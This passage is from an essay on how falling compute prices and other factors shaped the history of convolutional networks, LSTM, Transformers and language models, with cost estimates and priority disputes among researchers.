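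The training method can account for much of the remaining factor of about 15. The 1989 method adjusts the weights after every image. A large GPU could in principle do the 64,000 or so multiply-adds for one image in about a billionth of a second, but the software takes far longer than that to start each calculation, so the GPU sits idle nearly all the time. When Karpathy ran the unchanged program on an A100, it was slower than on the laptop.

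GPUs work well when they process many images at once, in a batch. Karpathy guessed that putting the whole training set into one batch on a GPU would make training another 100 times faster. An A100 GPU cost at least ten times as much as his laptop, so the gain per dollar would be a factor of ten or less. Even that is probably optimistic, because with the whole set in one batch, 23 passes adjust the weights only 23 times instead of 167,693, and the network would need many more passes to learn as much.

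The 1989 training run takes about 6 × 10^10 FLOP. An RTX 5090 at peak speed would finish it in less than a millisecond, but no real program for such a small network comes near that speed. Researchers whose methods can't use parallel hardware gain much less from cheaper compute than the price records suggest.

### Waiting through the 1990s

Despite the use of convolutional networks to read cheques, most machine-learning researchers lost interest in neural networks in the mid-1990s. LeCun blames slow computers, the small number of tasks with enough labelled data, the work of writing neural-network software from scratch and many institutions' reluctance to share their code. He writes that a typical workstation ran at about 10 million FLOP/s, and that training a simple convolutional network to read characters could take weeks. He and Léon Bottou had begun writing their own software in 1987, but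 it only became open source in 2002, when few people were still interested.

Bell Labs also tried to get ahead of the price trend with special chips. One, called ANNA, ran a convolutional network with 130,000 connections in about a millisecond, about 500 times faster than the best workstations. Under Schmidhuber's rule, that speedup was a lead of more than 13 years. But ANNA and a sister chip never quite reached commercial use, and the company chose software on ordinary signal-processing chips instead. Within two years, general-purpose reprogrammable chips could run the networks as fast as ANNA. Moravec's colleagues had the same experience with their homemade supercomputers for robot vision.

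LeCun also thinks hardware held back the training method itself. He writes that neural networks from the 1950s to the 1980s used on-off neurons because multiplication took so much computation, and that backpropagation became practical only when workstations approached a million multiply-adds a second. This may be true of most networks, but the neocognitron used continuous values in 1979, on a computer short of memory.

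### GPUs, DanNet and AlexNet

A convolutional layer suits a GPU because it does the same calculation at every position in an image and can do so for hundreds of images at once. The filters are small and reused often, so slow memory limits the calculation less than it does in many other programs. Sales to gamers had paid for the development of these chips, so a researcher could buy one for a few hundred dollars.

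Researchers had trained small networks on GPUs since 2004. According to Schmidhuber's survey *Deep Learning in Neural Networks* (2014), his group used a GPU in 2010 to set a record on MNIST with an ordinary deep network and plain backpropagation, helped by artificially distorted copies of the training digits. Until then, many people had thought that deep networks first needed a separate stage of training without labels.

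The group then moved to convolutional networks. Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2011), in *High-Performance Neural Networks for Visual Object Classification*, reported the best published results on three standard tests, with error rates of 0.35% on MNIST, 2.53% on photographs of toys and 19.51% on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny colour photographs. Schmidhuber later named the system DanNet, after Dan Cireşan, its lead developer.

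In August 2011, DanNet won a contest to recognise German traffic signs. The group trained 25 networks, each with about 1.5 million weights, and averaged their answers. Training them all took 37 hours on four GPUs. People misclassified 1.19% of the test images, and together the networks misclassified about half as many. The next-best neural network, from LeCun's laboratory at New York University, made three times as many errors as DanNet.

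AlexNet applied the same approach to a much larger problem. ImageNet's yearly contest asked programs to sort photographs into 1,000 categories after training on about 1.3 million labelled examples. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) describes AlexNet, which had 60 million weights and five convolutional layers. Training took five to six days on two GTX 580 gaming cards, which sold for roughly 500 dollars each. An answer counted as wrong if the right category wasn't among a program's five best guesses. By LeCun's rounded figures, AlexNet cut the error rate from 25% to 16%.

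| Network | Training data | Weights | Training time | Machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neocognitron, 1979 | 5 digits, each shown 20 times | 29,400 | Not published | Unnamed computer |
| Bell Labs digit network, 1989 | 7,291 digits | 9,760 | 3 days | SUN-4/260 workstation |
| DanNet for traffic signs, 2011 | About 39,000 photographs in 43 classes | 25 networks of 1.5 million | 37 hours | 4 gaming GPUs |
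| AlexNet, 2012 | 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes | 60 million | 5 to 6 days | 2 gaming GPUs |

AlexNet needs about 0.7 billion multiply-adds for each image, and its training made about 90 passes through the training set. Training therefore took roughly 5 × 10^17 FLOP, nearly eight million times as much as training the 1989 network. It would have taken more than 60,000 years on the SUN-4/260. No budget in 1989 could have covered that, so hardware was a barrier in this case.

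The GPUs also arrived earlier than the price trend implied. If the compute that a fixed sum buys had grown tenfold every five years from the SUN-4/260, training AlexNet in under a week would not have been possible until about 2022. It was done in 2012, on a much cheaper machine. The two gaming cards sustained about a trillion FLOP/s, a third of their peak, whereas Karpathy's laptop managed about 0.7 billion on the tiny digit network a decade later. The researchers gained so much because their method could keep thousands of small processors busy. For a short time, a student with two gaming cards could train one of the best image-recognition systems in the world.

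### Data, activation functions and software

Faster chips would have done little for AlexNet without ImageNet. When LeCun's group started, large labelled datasets existed for only a few tasks, such as reading handwriting and recognising speech. ImageNet's photographs came from the web, and thousands of online workers labelled them. Cheap electronics helped make both possible, but someone still had to decide to build the dataset.

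The ReLU needed no new hardware. Fukushima had introduced it in 1969 and used it in the neocognitron, and it takes less computation than the S-shaped functions that most researchers preferred. The slope of those functions is close to zero for large inputs, so backpropagation passes back almost no signal and the weights barely change. The ReLU avoids this for positive inputs because its slope there is always 1. Krizhevsky and colleagues found that a small test network with ReLUs reached a given training error six times faster than the same network with an S-shaped function. In Karpathy's tiny network, though, switching to ReLUs made no substantial difference by itself. The advantage seems to appear mainly in larger and deeper networks, which may be why few people noticed it while computers were slow.

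Dropout also had a forerunner, a 1990 method by Stephen Hanson called the stochastic delta rule. Dropout needs longer training to improve results, so slow computers would have made it less attractive.

Software affected how fast convolutional networks spread. Before 2012, they had set records in pedestrian detection and in labelling the regions of an image, but computer-vision researchers largely ignored them, according to LeCun. The AlexNet team published its code, and within two years almost everyone in the field was using convolutional networks. LeCun concludes that good results are "essential but not sufficient" and that a method also needs suitable hardware and simple open-source software. Although Schmidhuber's history titles one section "It's the Hardware, Stupid!", hardware alone does not easily explain the ReLU, the ignored records or the long-unpublished Bell Labs software.

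### Who invented what

LeCun writes that he "developed the first convolutional neural net" after joining Bell Labs in 1988. He doesn't name Fukushima in the historical part of his 2019 paper, although his group did in its 1989 paper. Schmidhuber credits Fukushima with the basic architecture and says that LeCun's team has "contributed improvements" since 1989. He adds that Alex Waibel had already combined convolution, shared weights and backpropagation for speech in 1987.

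Fukushima's and LeCun's accounts depend on what each counts as a convolutional network. Fukushima's network already had shared filters, pooling and several layers, so the architecture is his. LeCun has a good claim to the first convolutional network that learned by backpropagation to read real images, the version people went on to use. Calling that step "improvements" understates it, since the neocognitron's learning rule struggled to recognize ten digits.

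Schmidhuber and LeCun also differ about 2011 and 2012. Schmidhuber points out that DanNet won four contests in a row before AlexNet won ImageNet, and he calls AlexNet "similar". His timeline, *My First Deep Learning System of 1991 + Deep Learning Timeline 1962-2013* (2013), describes the ImageNet winner as a variant of the kind of network his group had used. LeCun agrees that Krizhevsky wasn't the first to run convolutional networks on GPUs and lists Schmidhuber's institute, IDSIA, among the places that had done it before. He credits AlexNet with an implementation efficient enough for very large networks and with a result that shocked vision researchers.

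The dates support Schmidhuber, who openly acknowledges that he is writing about his own team's work. But the traffic-sign contest had 43 categories and ImageNet had 1,000, so a win on ImageNet, the harder problem, was more likely to persuade doubters. The length of the delay depends more on who is counted as the inventor than on who is counted as the winner. Convolutional networks took 32 or 33 years to succeed with photographs if we count from Fukushima, and 22 or 23 if we count from LeCun.

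## Recurrent networks and attention, from 1991 to 2017

Speech and text come in order and vary in length, and from about 1990 until 2017 researchers mostly used recurrent neural networks to process them. The best-known of these, LSTM, appeared in 1997 and entered Google's translation service in 2016. The high price of compute explains much of that delay. Cheaper compute could not have removed the first obstacle, which was mathematical, and it eventually helped a rival design, the Transformer, more than it helped LSTM.

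### The vanishing gradient

A recurrent network reads a sequence one item at a time and keeps a running memory, called its state. In the simplest case the state is a single number h, and at step t the network computes

h_t = f(w × h_(t−1) + u × x_t)

where x_t is the new input, w and u are weights, and f is an S-shaped function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The weights stay the same at every step, so one small network can read a sequence of any length.

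Backpropagation treats a sequence of 100 steps as a network with 100 layers. As the error signal travels back from the last step to the first, every step multiplies it by the weight w and by the slope of f. The slope of the logistic function, the usual S-shaped choice for f, never exceeds 0.25, so with w = 2 each step at least halves the signal. Less than a thousandth of it is left after 10 steps, and less than 10^−30 after 100. The network can learn from the last few inputs but gets practically no information about the early ones. Larger weights can cause the opposite problem. If each step multiplies the signal by 1.1, it grows almost 14,000-fold over 100 steps and the weights swing wildly.

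Sepp Hochreiter analysed both problems in 1991 in his diploma thesis at the Technical University of Munich, where he was Schmidhuber's student. Faster computers would have helped him little, because making up for a signal 10^30 times too weak by training longer would take 10^30 times the compute, or 150 years of progress at Schmidhuber's rate. A larger step size doesn't help either, because it magnifies the influence of recent inputs by the same factor.

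### How LSTM keeps the signal alive

Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1997), in *Long Short-Term Memory*, got around this with a memory cell whose connection to itself has a weight of exactly 1 and no S-shaped function. Each step then multiplies the error signal by 1, and a thousand steps leave it unchanged. The cell's state s changes only by addition:

s_t = s_(t−1) + i_t × g_t

Here g_t is the new content, which the network computes from the current input and its own previous outputs. The network also computes the input gate i_t, a number between 0 and 1. A value near 0 leaves the memory unchanged, and a value near 1 writes the new content to it. An output gate controls when the rest of the network can read the memory. Without gates, a single weight would have to admit the inputs that matter and block the ones that don't, so training would push it in opposite directions. Around 2000, Schmidhuber's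 group added a forget gate, which multiplies s_(t−1) by a number between 0 and 1 so that the cell can clear its memory. Most people now use the version with a forget gate.

All the 1997 tests were artificial. In one, the network read one of two nearly identical sequences and had to predict the last symbol, which always matched the first. With a gap of ten steps, ordinary recurrent training failed in every trial, even after five million sequences. LSTM succeeded every time with a gap of 100, after about 5,000 sequences on average. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber had also found that guessing weights at random solved several published benchmarks faster than the methods proposed for them, so they built harder ones. In the hardest of these, the gap was at least 1,000 steps of random distracting symbols, and LSTM needed 49,000 sequences.

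These networks had between 93 and 10,504 weights, and the one for the 1,000-step task had 6,064. At roughly ten FLOP per weight per step, training that network took about 3 × 10^12 FLOP, or three and a half days at the 10 million FLOP/s that LeCun gives for a workstation of the period.

### Speech recognition and Google Translate

Real applications took another ten years or more. In 2006 Schmidhuber's group published connectionist temporal classification, which trains a network on recordings and their transcripts without anyone marking when each sound occurs. The group combined it with LSTM for speech in 2007 and won three handwriting contests with the combination in 2009. According to Schmidhuber, the combination had dramatically improved Google's speech recognition by 2015, and in 2016 LSTM was using more than a quarter of the computing power of the AI chips in Google's data centres, compared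 with 5% for convolutional networks.

*Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (Wu, Schuster and colleagues, 2016) describes a network with two stacks of eight LSTM layers and 1,024 cells per layer. The encoder stack reads the source sentence, and the decoder stack writes the translation one piece of a word at a time. Before writing each piece, the decoder uses an attention mechanism to take a weighted average of the encoder's outputs across all positions in the source sentence, giving more weight to the positions that matter most for that piece.

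The layer sizes of Google's translation network imply roughly 270 million weights, about 26,000 times as many as the largest 1997 network. Training on a public set of 36 million English-French sentence pairs took six days on 96 Nvidia K80 GPUs, and refinement took about three more. Google's own collections of translated text were 100 to 1,000 times larger than the public set. In side-by-side comparisons, people found 60% fewer errors in the network's translations than in those from Google's previous system.

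### Did compute have to get 1,000 times cheaper?

In 2001 Felix Gers, one of Schmidhuber's students, showed that LSTM could learn simple artificial languages that hidden Markov models cannot, such as the set of strings with some number of a's followed by the same number of b's. Schmidhuber writes that after that, "compute still had to get 1000 times cheaper" before LSTM could translate. Google's system came 15 years later. His rate gives a factor of exactly 1,000 over 15 years, so he probably got the figure by applying that rate again.

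*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) put the training compute of Google's earlier English-to-French system at 1.4 × 10^20 FLOP. That matches 96 K80 GPUs running at 2.8 trillion FLOP/s for six days, so it measures chip time rather than the arithmetic the network needed. Amazon began renting out K80s in 2016 at 90 cents an hour, and at that price the six-day run would have cost about 12,000 dollars. Google's best result averaged eight models, each with extra refinement, which would have cost roughly 150,000 dollars in total.

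At 1,000 times the price, the basic run would have cost 12 million dollars in 2001. The fastest supercomputer that year, IBM's ASCI White, cost about 110 million dollars and sustained about 7 trillion FLOP/s, so the run would have taken it more than seven months. If the machine's price is spread over a five-year working life, those months cost about 14 million dollars. Clusters of ordinary PCs were cheaper, so a thousandfold difference is probably an overestimate, though not an absurd one.

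Falling prices explain only part of the move from the 2001 experiments to Google's product, because Google's training run was also far larger. If the 2001 networks needed about as much compute as those of 1997, Google's run took nearly 50 million times more. By Schmidhuber's reckoning, cheaper hardware accounts for a factor of 1,000. The remaining factor of 50,000 came from spending thousands of dollars on a run instead of less than a dollar. Someone who kept to the smaller budget would have had to wait until 2039 to match Google's run. A researcher with 1,000 dollars for a single run could have repeated the basic training in about 2021.

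Google also depended on ideas developed after 2001. Researchers proposed the design with two connected LSTMs, and attention between them, in 2014. Wu and colleagues found that plain stacks of LSTM layers worked well up to four layers, barely with six and very poorly beyond eight. They fixed this with residual connections, which add each layer's input to its output so that the error signal passes back through the layers more easily. The LSTM cell uses much the same method between time steps.

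### Networks that set the weights of other networks

While Hochreiter was working on vanishing gradients, Schmidhuber was trying to give networks a larger short-term memory. An ordinary network stores what it has just seen in its activations, the numbers its units produce. It has many more weights than activations, but the weights normally stay fixed after training. In papers from 1991 to 1993, Schmidhuber described a slow network, trained by gradient descent, that continually changes the weights of a fast one. With H units, storing short-term memory in the weights increases it from about H numbers to about H^2.

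Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021), in *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers*, set out the mathematics. For each input x, the slow network computes two lists of numbers, now called a key k and a value v. It then adds their outer product to the fast weights W. The outer product v ⊗ k is a grid in which the cell in row i and column j holds v_i × k_j:

W_t = W_(t−1) + v_t ⊗ k_t

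The network reads the memory by multiplying W by a list of numbers q, called the query. Suppose the network stores the value 5 under the key (1, 0) and the value 7 under the key (0, 1). Then W = (5, 7), and the query (0, 1) returns 0 × 5 + 1 × 7 = 7.

Attention in the Transformer, which Vaswani and colleagues introduced in 2017, also uses keys, values and queries, but it keeps every key-value pair. For each query, it computes a score for every stored key by multiplying the query and the key number by number and adding up the products. Softmax then turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, by taking the exponential of each score and dividing it by the sum of the exponentials. The output is the average of the values with those weights.

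Without the softmax, the output is just the sum of each value times its score, v_1(k_1·q) + v_2(k_2·q) + …, and since q appears in every term it can come out of the sum:

(v_1 ⊗ k_1 + v_2 ⊗ k_2 + …) q = W q

This is the fast-weight memory. The step is exact and turns a list that grows with the text into a grid of fixed size. In 2020 Katharopoulos and colleagues used this step to build what they called a linear Transformer. They replaced the exponential with a function that splits into a part for the key and a part for the query, and kept the division that makes the weights add up to 1.

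Apart from that division, Schmidhuber's networks of the early 1990s and the linear Transformer use the same kind of memory. There are two smaller differences. The 1991 version applied another function to W after each update, and it read the memory with the input itself, while a Transformer computes a separate query.

The ordinary Transformer differs more, because it keeps the softmax, which can single out one stored pair almost completely. With scores of 10 and 0, the first value gets over 99.99% of the weight. A fixed grid can't do this. If the network in the earlier example stored 7 under the key (0.6, 0.8), which overlaps with (1, 0), W would become (9.2, 5.6), and the query (1, 0) would return 9.2 instead of 5. When keys have 64 numbers, at most 64 of them can be stored without interfering with each other. Schlag and colleagues therefore proposed a better update, which first looks up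 the value already stored under a key and then writes only a correction. *Going Beyond Linear Transformers with Recurrent Fast Weight Programmers* (2021) calls the result the Delta Net.

Besides adding the softmax, Vaswani and colleagues designed the 2017 Transformer to run eight sets of keys, values and queries side by side in each layer, so that it could attend to several things at once. They added a pattern of sine and cosine values to each input to mark its position, since attention by itself ignores order. They stacked six encoder and six decoder layers with residual connections, and showed that a network with no recurrence could set records in translation.

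### The priority dispute

In *Deep Learning* (2019, later revised), a history of his group's work, Schmidhuber argues that these modern methods have their roots in his Munich laboratory. He points out that he wrote about learning "internal spotlights of attention" in 1993. *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited* (2022), also from his group, credits Ba and colleagues with showing in 2016 that attention without the softmax is equivalent to his networks of the 1990s.

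One argument against Schmidhuber is that Vaswani and colleagues drew on the attention mechanisms that translation researchers had developed since 2014, and the connection to fast weights played no visible part in their design. He also hadn't shown that his networks worked on anything close to real translation when he published them. Others can use his kind of argument against him, since Christoph von der Malsburg proposed fast-changing weights in 1981, and memories made of outer products go back at least to Karl Steinbuch in 1961. Schlag and colleagues acknowledge both precedents but reply that the earlier systems followed fixed rules, whereas Schmidhuber's learned what to store.

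I think that reply is good, but it supports a narrower claim than readers tend to take from it. Schmidhuber was the first to train a network by gradient descent to write and read such a memory. That memory is the core of the linear Transformer, which few people used when he made the claim, and is related to the Transformer in general use. He has also overlooked earlier work himself. In 1987 he published what he thought was the first paper on genetic programming, and later found that Nichael Cramer had published one in 1985.

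Sepp Hochreiter analyzed the vanishing gradient in his 1991 thesis, and Yoshua Bengio and colleagues published a very similar analysis in 1994.

### Why attention displaced recurrence

A recurrent network can't compute its state at step 50 until it has finished step 49. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), a textbook introduction, concludes that training time grows in proportion to the length of the sequence, however much hardware is available. An attention layer can instead compare all pairs of positions at the same time.

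Vaswani and colleagues compared the computation in recurrent and attention layers for n positions and d numbers per position. A recurrent layer needs on the order of n × d^2 operations in n successive steps, and an attention layer needs n^2 × d operations in a constant number of steps. For a 50-token sentence with d = 512, that is about 13 million operations for recurrence and 1.3 million for attention. Attention needs more operations than recurrence once the text is longer than d tokens, and about ten times as many at 5,000 tokens.

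Processor clock speeds have barely risen since about 2005, so nearly all later gains in compute per dollar have come from doing more operations at once. Recurrent networks benefit little from this when processing a single sequence, because each step must wait for the one before. Engineers could keep a GPU busy by training on many sentences together, and Google used batches of 128, but memory limits how many long sequences fit on a chip.

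Google's engineers also had to design around the problem. They put each of the eight layers on its own GPU and let each layer start before the one below had finished. Reading the sentence in both directions helps translation, but a layer that does so must wait for the end of the sentence. The engineers did this only in the bottom layer, because doing it in every layer would have left only two GPUs working at a time. When the trained system translated text, a machine with 88 CPU threads was 2.3 times faster than a K80 GPU. Wu and colleagues attributed this partly to moving data between the GPU and the main computer at every step. Transformers also write their output one token at a time, so their advantage is mainly in training.

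The table compares the systems. BLEU is a score from 0 to 100 that measures how closely a translation matches human ones.

| System | Weights | Hardware and time | Training compute | BLEU, English to French |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, 1,000-step task, 1997 | 6,064 | About 3.5 days on a workstation (estimate) | 3 × 10^12 FLOP (estimate) | None |
| Google's LSTM system, 2016 | 270 million (estimate) | 96 K80s, 6 days, plus refinement | 1.4 × 10^20 FLOP | 39.9 |
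| Large Transformer, 2017 | 213 million | 8 P100s, 3.5 days | 2.3 × 10^19 FLOP | 41.8 |

The Transformer did better with a sixth of the compute. A smaller version trained in 12 hours on the eight GPUs, or 96 GPU-hours, which a researcher could rent for a few hundred dollars. It beat every earlier system in English-to-German translation, including averages of several models. Finding the design cost far more. Niki Parmar, one of the team, tested "countless model variants", according to the paper's note on contributions.

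### The hardware lottery

In *The Hardware Lottery* (2020), Sara Hooker, then a researcher at Google, named this kind of outcome. She says an idea wins the hardware lottery when it succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, rather than because it is better than the alternatives.

In "The Hardware Lottery", Sara Hooker's first example is Charles Babbage, who designed a programmable computer in 1837 but never built it, partly because he couldn't get parts made precisely enough. Others rediscovered his ideas a century later. Her main example is neural networks. Researchers had backpropagation and convolutional networks by 1989, but the field took decades to accept them. She blames the delay on ordinary processors, which handle complicated instructions well but fetch data through a narrow channel, so they spend most of their time waiting for data during large matrix multiplications.

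Specialised machines did not solve the problem, because they lacked customers and shared software. The Connection Machine, which also disappointed Moravec, was designed for logic programs, and its maker went bankrupt after it lost its military funding. GPUs avoided these problems because gamers bought them. Hooker notes that a Google team used 16,000 processor cores in 2012 to train a network that recognised cats, and that a year later another team did it with two processor cores and four GPUs.

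Software can also determine which research ideas succeed. Until the 1990s, most AI students learned LISP and Prolog, languages made for logical rules. Neural networks were awkward to write in these languages, and Sara Hooker argues in "The Hardware Lottery" that this helped rule-based AI stay popular.

Hooker worries most about the present, when a new chip costs 30 to 80 million dollars and takes two to three years to develop, so companies build chips for methods that already make money. Her example is capsule networks, a 2017 design meant to handle rotated objects better than convolutional networks do. They run reasonably well on ordinary processors but very slowly on GPUs and Google's AI chips. Her remedies include tools that show researchers how their method would run on different chips, and public funding for unusual hardware.

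The weakness of the argument, as Hooker admits, is that nobody can rerun history with different chips, so it is hard to tell an unlucky idea from a bad one. Capsule networks may simply not be very good. Her definition also depends on what "better" means. Most users would call a method better if it gives the best result for the compute they can buy, and it does so partly because it fits the hardware.

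Sara Hooker's "The Hardware Lottery" oversimplifies some of the history. Zuse built his 1941 computer from relays, which telegraph engineers had used for a century, so a lack of parts doesn't fully explain the gap between Babbage's designs and working computers. Hooker writes that networks with many layers couldn't be trained on ordinary processors, yet LSTM learned across 1,000 time steps on the machines of 1997, though only on toy problems. The vanishing gradient was at least partly why most deep networks of that time failed to train.

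Sara Hooker's "The Hardware Lottery" doesn't discuss recurrence and attention, but researchers working on alternatives to the Transformer have since applied the title phrase to them. The hardware was not entirely unsuited to recurrence, since Google's AI chips were running a great deal of LSTM in 2016. But the effect of hardware can be tested approximately in this case. If recurrence lost mainly because it was sequential, then a recurrent network that can train in parallel should do about as well as a Transformer.

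### Recurrent networks in parallel form

Such networks exist. The trick is to make the update a plain multiplication and addition, s_t = a_t × s_(t−1) + b_t, where a_t and b_t depend only on the input at step t. Two steps then combine into one of the same form:

s_2 = (a_2 × a_1) × s_0 + (a_2 × b_1 + b_2)

A GPU can combine all neighbouring pairs of steps at once, then pairs of those results, and so on, so 1,024 steps take ten rounds. This doesn't work for the 1997 LSTM, because its gates depend on the previous output.

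State-space models, whose equations come from control engineering, use updates of this kind. Albert Gu and Tri Dao released one called Mamba in December 2023 and reported that their version with about three billion weights matched Transformers twice its size. In 2024 a group that included Bengio changed LSTM's gates so that they no longer depended on previous outputs. The resulting "minimal" LSTM could be trained in parallel and did about as well as a Transformer on a small text-prediction task.

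Hochreiter's group published xLSTM the same year. One of its two types of memory cell stores outer products of keys and values in a grid, with gates to control writing and forgetting, so it combines LSTM with the fast weights of 1991. In 2025 the group released a version with seven billion weights and reported that it performed comparably to other models of that size and generated text faster. These are the developers' own comparisons, and they suggest that, at these sizes, recurrent networks fell behind in large part because they computed sequentially.

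Attention may not have won by luck alone. Schlag and colleagues' correcting update is now in large commercial models, after others worked out how to compute it in parallel, but usually alongside ordinary attention. Alibaba's Qwen3-Next, from 2025, uses a gated form of the update in three of every four layers and attention in the fourth. A fixed-size memory still loses details in a long text, and an attention layer can look them up.

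## Predicting the next word, from Shannon to large language models

A chatbot starts as a network trained on enormous amounts of text to predict the next token. Claude Shannon, a mathematician at Bell Labs, published that idea in 1948 and tried it out using only a book. OpenAI released its first GPT model 70 years later, in 2018. That delay was more than twice as long as the one for convolutional networks, and the price of compute explains most of it, at least up to 2012.

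### Shannon's book and its tables

Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, treated English as a random process in which the probability of each symbol depends on the symbols before it. His alphabet had 27 symbols, the letters and a space. When he chose each symbol according to how often it follows the previous two, he got near-words such as "pondenome" and "demonstures". When he instead chose whole words, each according to how often it follows the word before, the text included "the character of this point is therefore another method for the letters".

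Shannon did this without a table of frequencies. To continue from the word "the", he opened a book at random, read until he met "the", and wrote down the word after it. Then he opened the book somewhere else and looked for that new word. Common successors turn up more often, so the method picks words with roughly the right odds. He stopped at pairs of words because "the labor involved becomes enormous at the next stage", where he would have had to search for a pair instead of a single word. A word that makes up a thousandth of all text turns up after a few pages, but a particular pair may appear only once in a million words, the length of about ten novels.

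A computer can replace the book with a table that counts how often each symbol follows each possible context. Such a table is called an n-gram model, where n is the length of the sequences counted. With 27 symbols there are 729 pairs, 19,683 triples and about 282 billion sequences of eight. Tables of words are much larger, since a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, roughly the size GPT-2 used, gives 2.5 billion pairs, 125 trillion triples and 6 × 10^18 sequences of four. Epoch AI's *Machine Learning Trends* puts all the public text people have ever written at around 300 trillion tokens. That is two or three tokens for each cell in the table of triples, and one for every 20,000 cells in the table of fours.

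Most cells ought to be nearly empty, since nobody writes most combinations of words. But counts don't distinguish combinations that make no sense from those nobody has written yet, and a faster computer doesn't solve that problem.

Shannon also supplied a measure of predictability, entropy, which is the average of −log2(p), where p is the probability of the symbol that comes next. If all 27 symbols were equally likely, each would carry 4.75 bits. Shannon estimated that the structure of English over stretches of up to about eight letters halves that figure. Developers still train language models by using gradient descent to reduce nearly the same quantity, the average loss per token. A model that gives the correct next token a probability of 1/8 has a loss of 3 bits on that token.

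### IBM's translation system

Warren Weaver, who wrote about information theory with Shannon, suggested in 1949 that computers could use statistics to translate. Little came of the idea for almost forty years. Wilks (1993) cites a 1956 article that proposed translating by guessing successive words but contained almost no experiments.

A speech recognition group at IBM eventually did the work, but first it had to find text. Brown and Mercer recall in *Twenty Years of Bitext* (2013) that the group wanted ordinary sentences with a vocabulary of 1,000 words. They hired typists to copy about a million words of children's books, but even those used too many different words, and they ended up with a million and a half words of laser patents. Later they got 100 million words of legal depositions, which IBM had paid hundreds of keypunch operators to type during an antitrust case. An oil company, worried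 about secrecy, gave them only a sorted list of the eleven-word snippets in its documents. Nearly every snippet appeared only once, so the team could reassemble the original text.

Canada's parliament publishes its debates in French and English, which gave the group about 100 million words in each language. Brown, Cocke and colleagues (1990), in *A Statistical Approach to Machine Translation*, took a French sentence T and looked for the English sentence S that maximises

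Pr(S) × Pr(T | S)

The first factor is the probability of S as a piece of English, which the group estimated from pairs of words, as Shannon had. The second is the probability that a translator would turn S into T. On 73 new sentences with a small vocabulary, the system produced a reasonable translation 48% of the time.

On the 1,000-word task, the word-pair model had a perplexity of 78, while the word-triple model, which looks back one word further, had a perplexity of about 9. Perplexity is 2 raised to the average loss in bits, so a perplexity of 78 means the model is as unsure as if it were choosing among 78 equally likely words.

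Brown and colleagues thought Weaver's idea had stalled because computers were weak and machine-readable text was lacking. By 1990 the text was available, but they used only about 1% of it for the translation model and 10% for the English model. Slow computers were probably part of the reason, since translating one ten-word sentence took ten minutes.

Opinion was also against the group. An anonymous reviewer of its first paper wrote in 1988 that the field had "universally recognized" the statistical approach as mistaken by 1950, and that "the crude force of computers is not science". Peter Brown pointed out that computers of about 1950 could store between 20 and 2,000 ten-digit numbers. The largest of them could have held a table of Shannon's letter pairs, but not one of letter triples.

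### Networks instead of tables

A neural network can give a probability to a sentence nobody has written, because it doesn't keep a separate count for every sequence. In 1990 the cognitive scientist Jeffrey Elman trained a small recurrent network to predict the next word in about 27,000 words of made-up two- and three-word sentences, using a vocabulary of 29 words. The network was given no labels, but its internal states came to separate nouns from verbs and living things from objects. Training took roughly 3 × 10^10 FLOP, less than an hour on a workstation of the day, so the price of compute did not limit this experiment.

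Yoshua Bengio and colleagues applied the idea to real text in *A Neural Probabilistic Language Model* (2003). Their network learns a list of up to 100 numbers for each word, and words used in similar ways end up with similar lists. Training on a sentence about a cat walking in the bedroom therefore also raises the probability of one about a dog running in a room. The network predicted each word from the previous five, with a vocabulary of about 18,000 words. A table with a probability for every possible next word after every five-word sequence would need about 3 × 10^25 cells, while the network had about 12 million weights.

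Their largest run used 14 million words of news and reached a perplexity of 109, against 117 for the best n-gram model. It took three weeks on 40 processors, and the team stopped after five passes through the text, when the network still showed no sign of overfitting. Compute was clearly the limit. The improvement was also small enough that most people who built speech or translation systems kept using n-gram models.

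OpenAI's GPT models are Transformers that also predict the next word, but from far longer passages. Epoch AI estimates their training compute, and that of the earlier networks can be calculated from their size and the amount of text they were trained on.

| Model | Training text | Looks back | Training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM's English model, 1990 | 12 million words | 1 word | Counting only |
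| Elman's network, 1990 | 27,000 words | A running state | 3 × 10^10 FLOP |
| Bengio's network, 2003 | 14 million words | 5 words | About 4 × 10^15 FLOP |
| GPT-1, 2018 | About 7,000 books | 512 tokens | 1.8 × 10^19 FLOP |
| GPT-2, 2019 | 8 million web pages | 1,024 tokens | 1.9 × 10^21 FLOP |
| GPT-3, 2020 | 300 billion tokens | 2,048 tokens | 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP |

Training GPT-3 took about 17,000 times as much compute as training GPT-1 had two years earlier. Under Schmidhuber's rule, a dollar buys about 2.5 times as much compute after two years, so nearly all of the remaining increase came from higher spending.

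### A frontier model on ENIAC

MIT FutureTech's *How Much Would It Have Cost Claude Shannon to Train Claude Opus?* (2026) estimates the cost of a 10^26 FLOP training run, which the research group takes as the size of a current frontier model, on three generations of hardware. These are ENIAC, the American army's electronic computer of 1946, the Titan supercomputer of 2012, and rented H100s. For ENIAC and Titan, the paper adds the purchase price to the electricity bill and divides by all the arithmetic the machine could do in its working life.

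| | ENIAC, 1946 | Titan, 2012 | Rented H100, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | $487,000 | $97 million | None |
| Electricity over its life | $237,000 (9 years) | $30 million (7 years) | Included in the rent |
| Rent | None | None | $1.50 an hour |
| Speed | 500 FLOP/s | 2.7 × 10^16 FLOP/s | 9.9 × 10^14 FLOP/s |
| Share of speed achieved | 100% | 25% | 40% |
| Output | 1.4 × 10^11 FLOP per machine | 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP per machine | 1.4 × 10^18 FLOP per hour |
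| Needed for 10^26 FLOP | 700 trillion machines | 67 machines | 70 million hours |
| Cost in 2026 dollars | 9 × 10^21 | 12 billion | 105 million |

The ENIAC cost is about 70 million times the world's present annual output. The post's inputs produce its three totals, but its comparison of ENIAC with Titan is wrong. It gives a 719 trillion-fold fall in cost, but the correct figure is 719 billion, or about 750 billion if calculated from the rounded totals, so "trillion" was written in place of "billion". The 114-fold fall from Titan to the present is correct.

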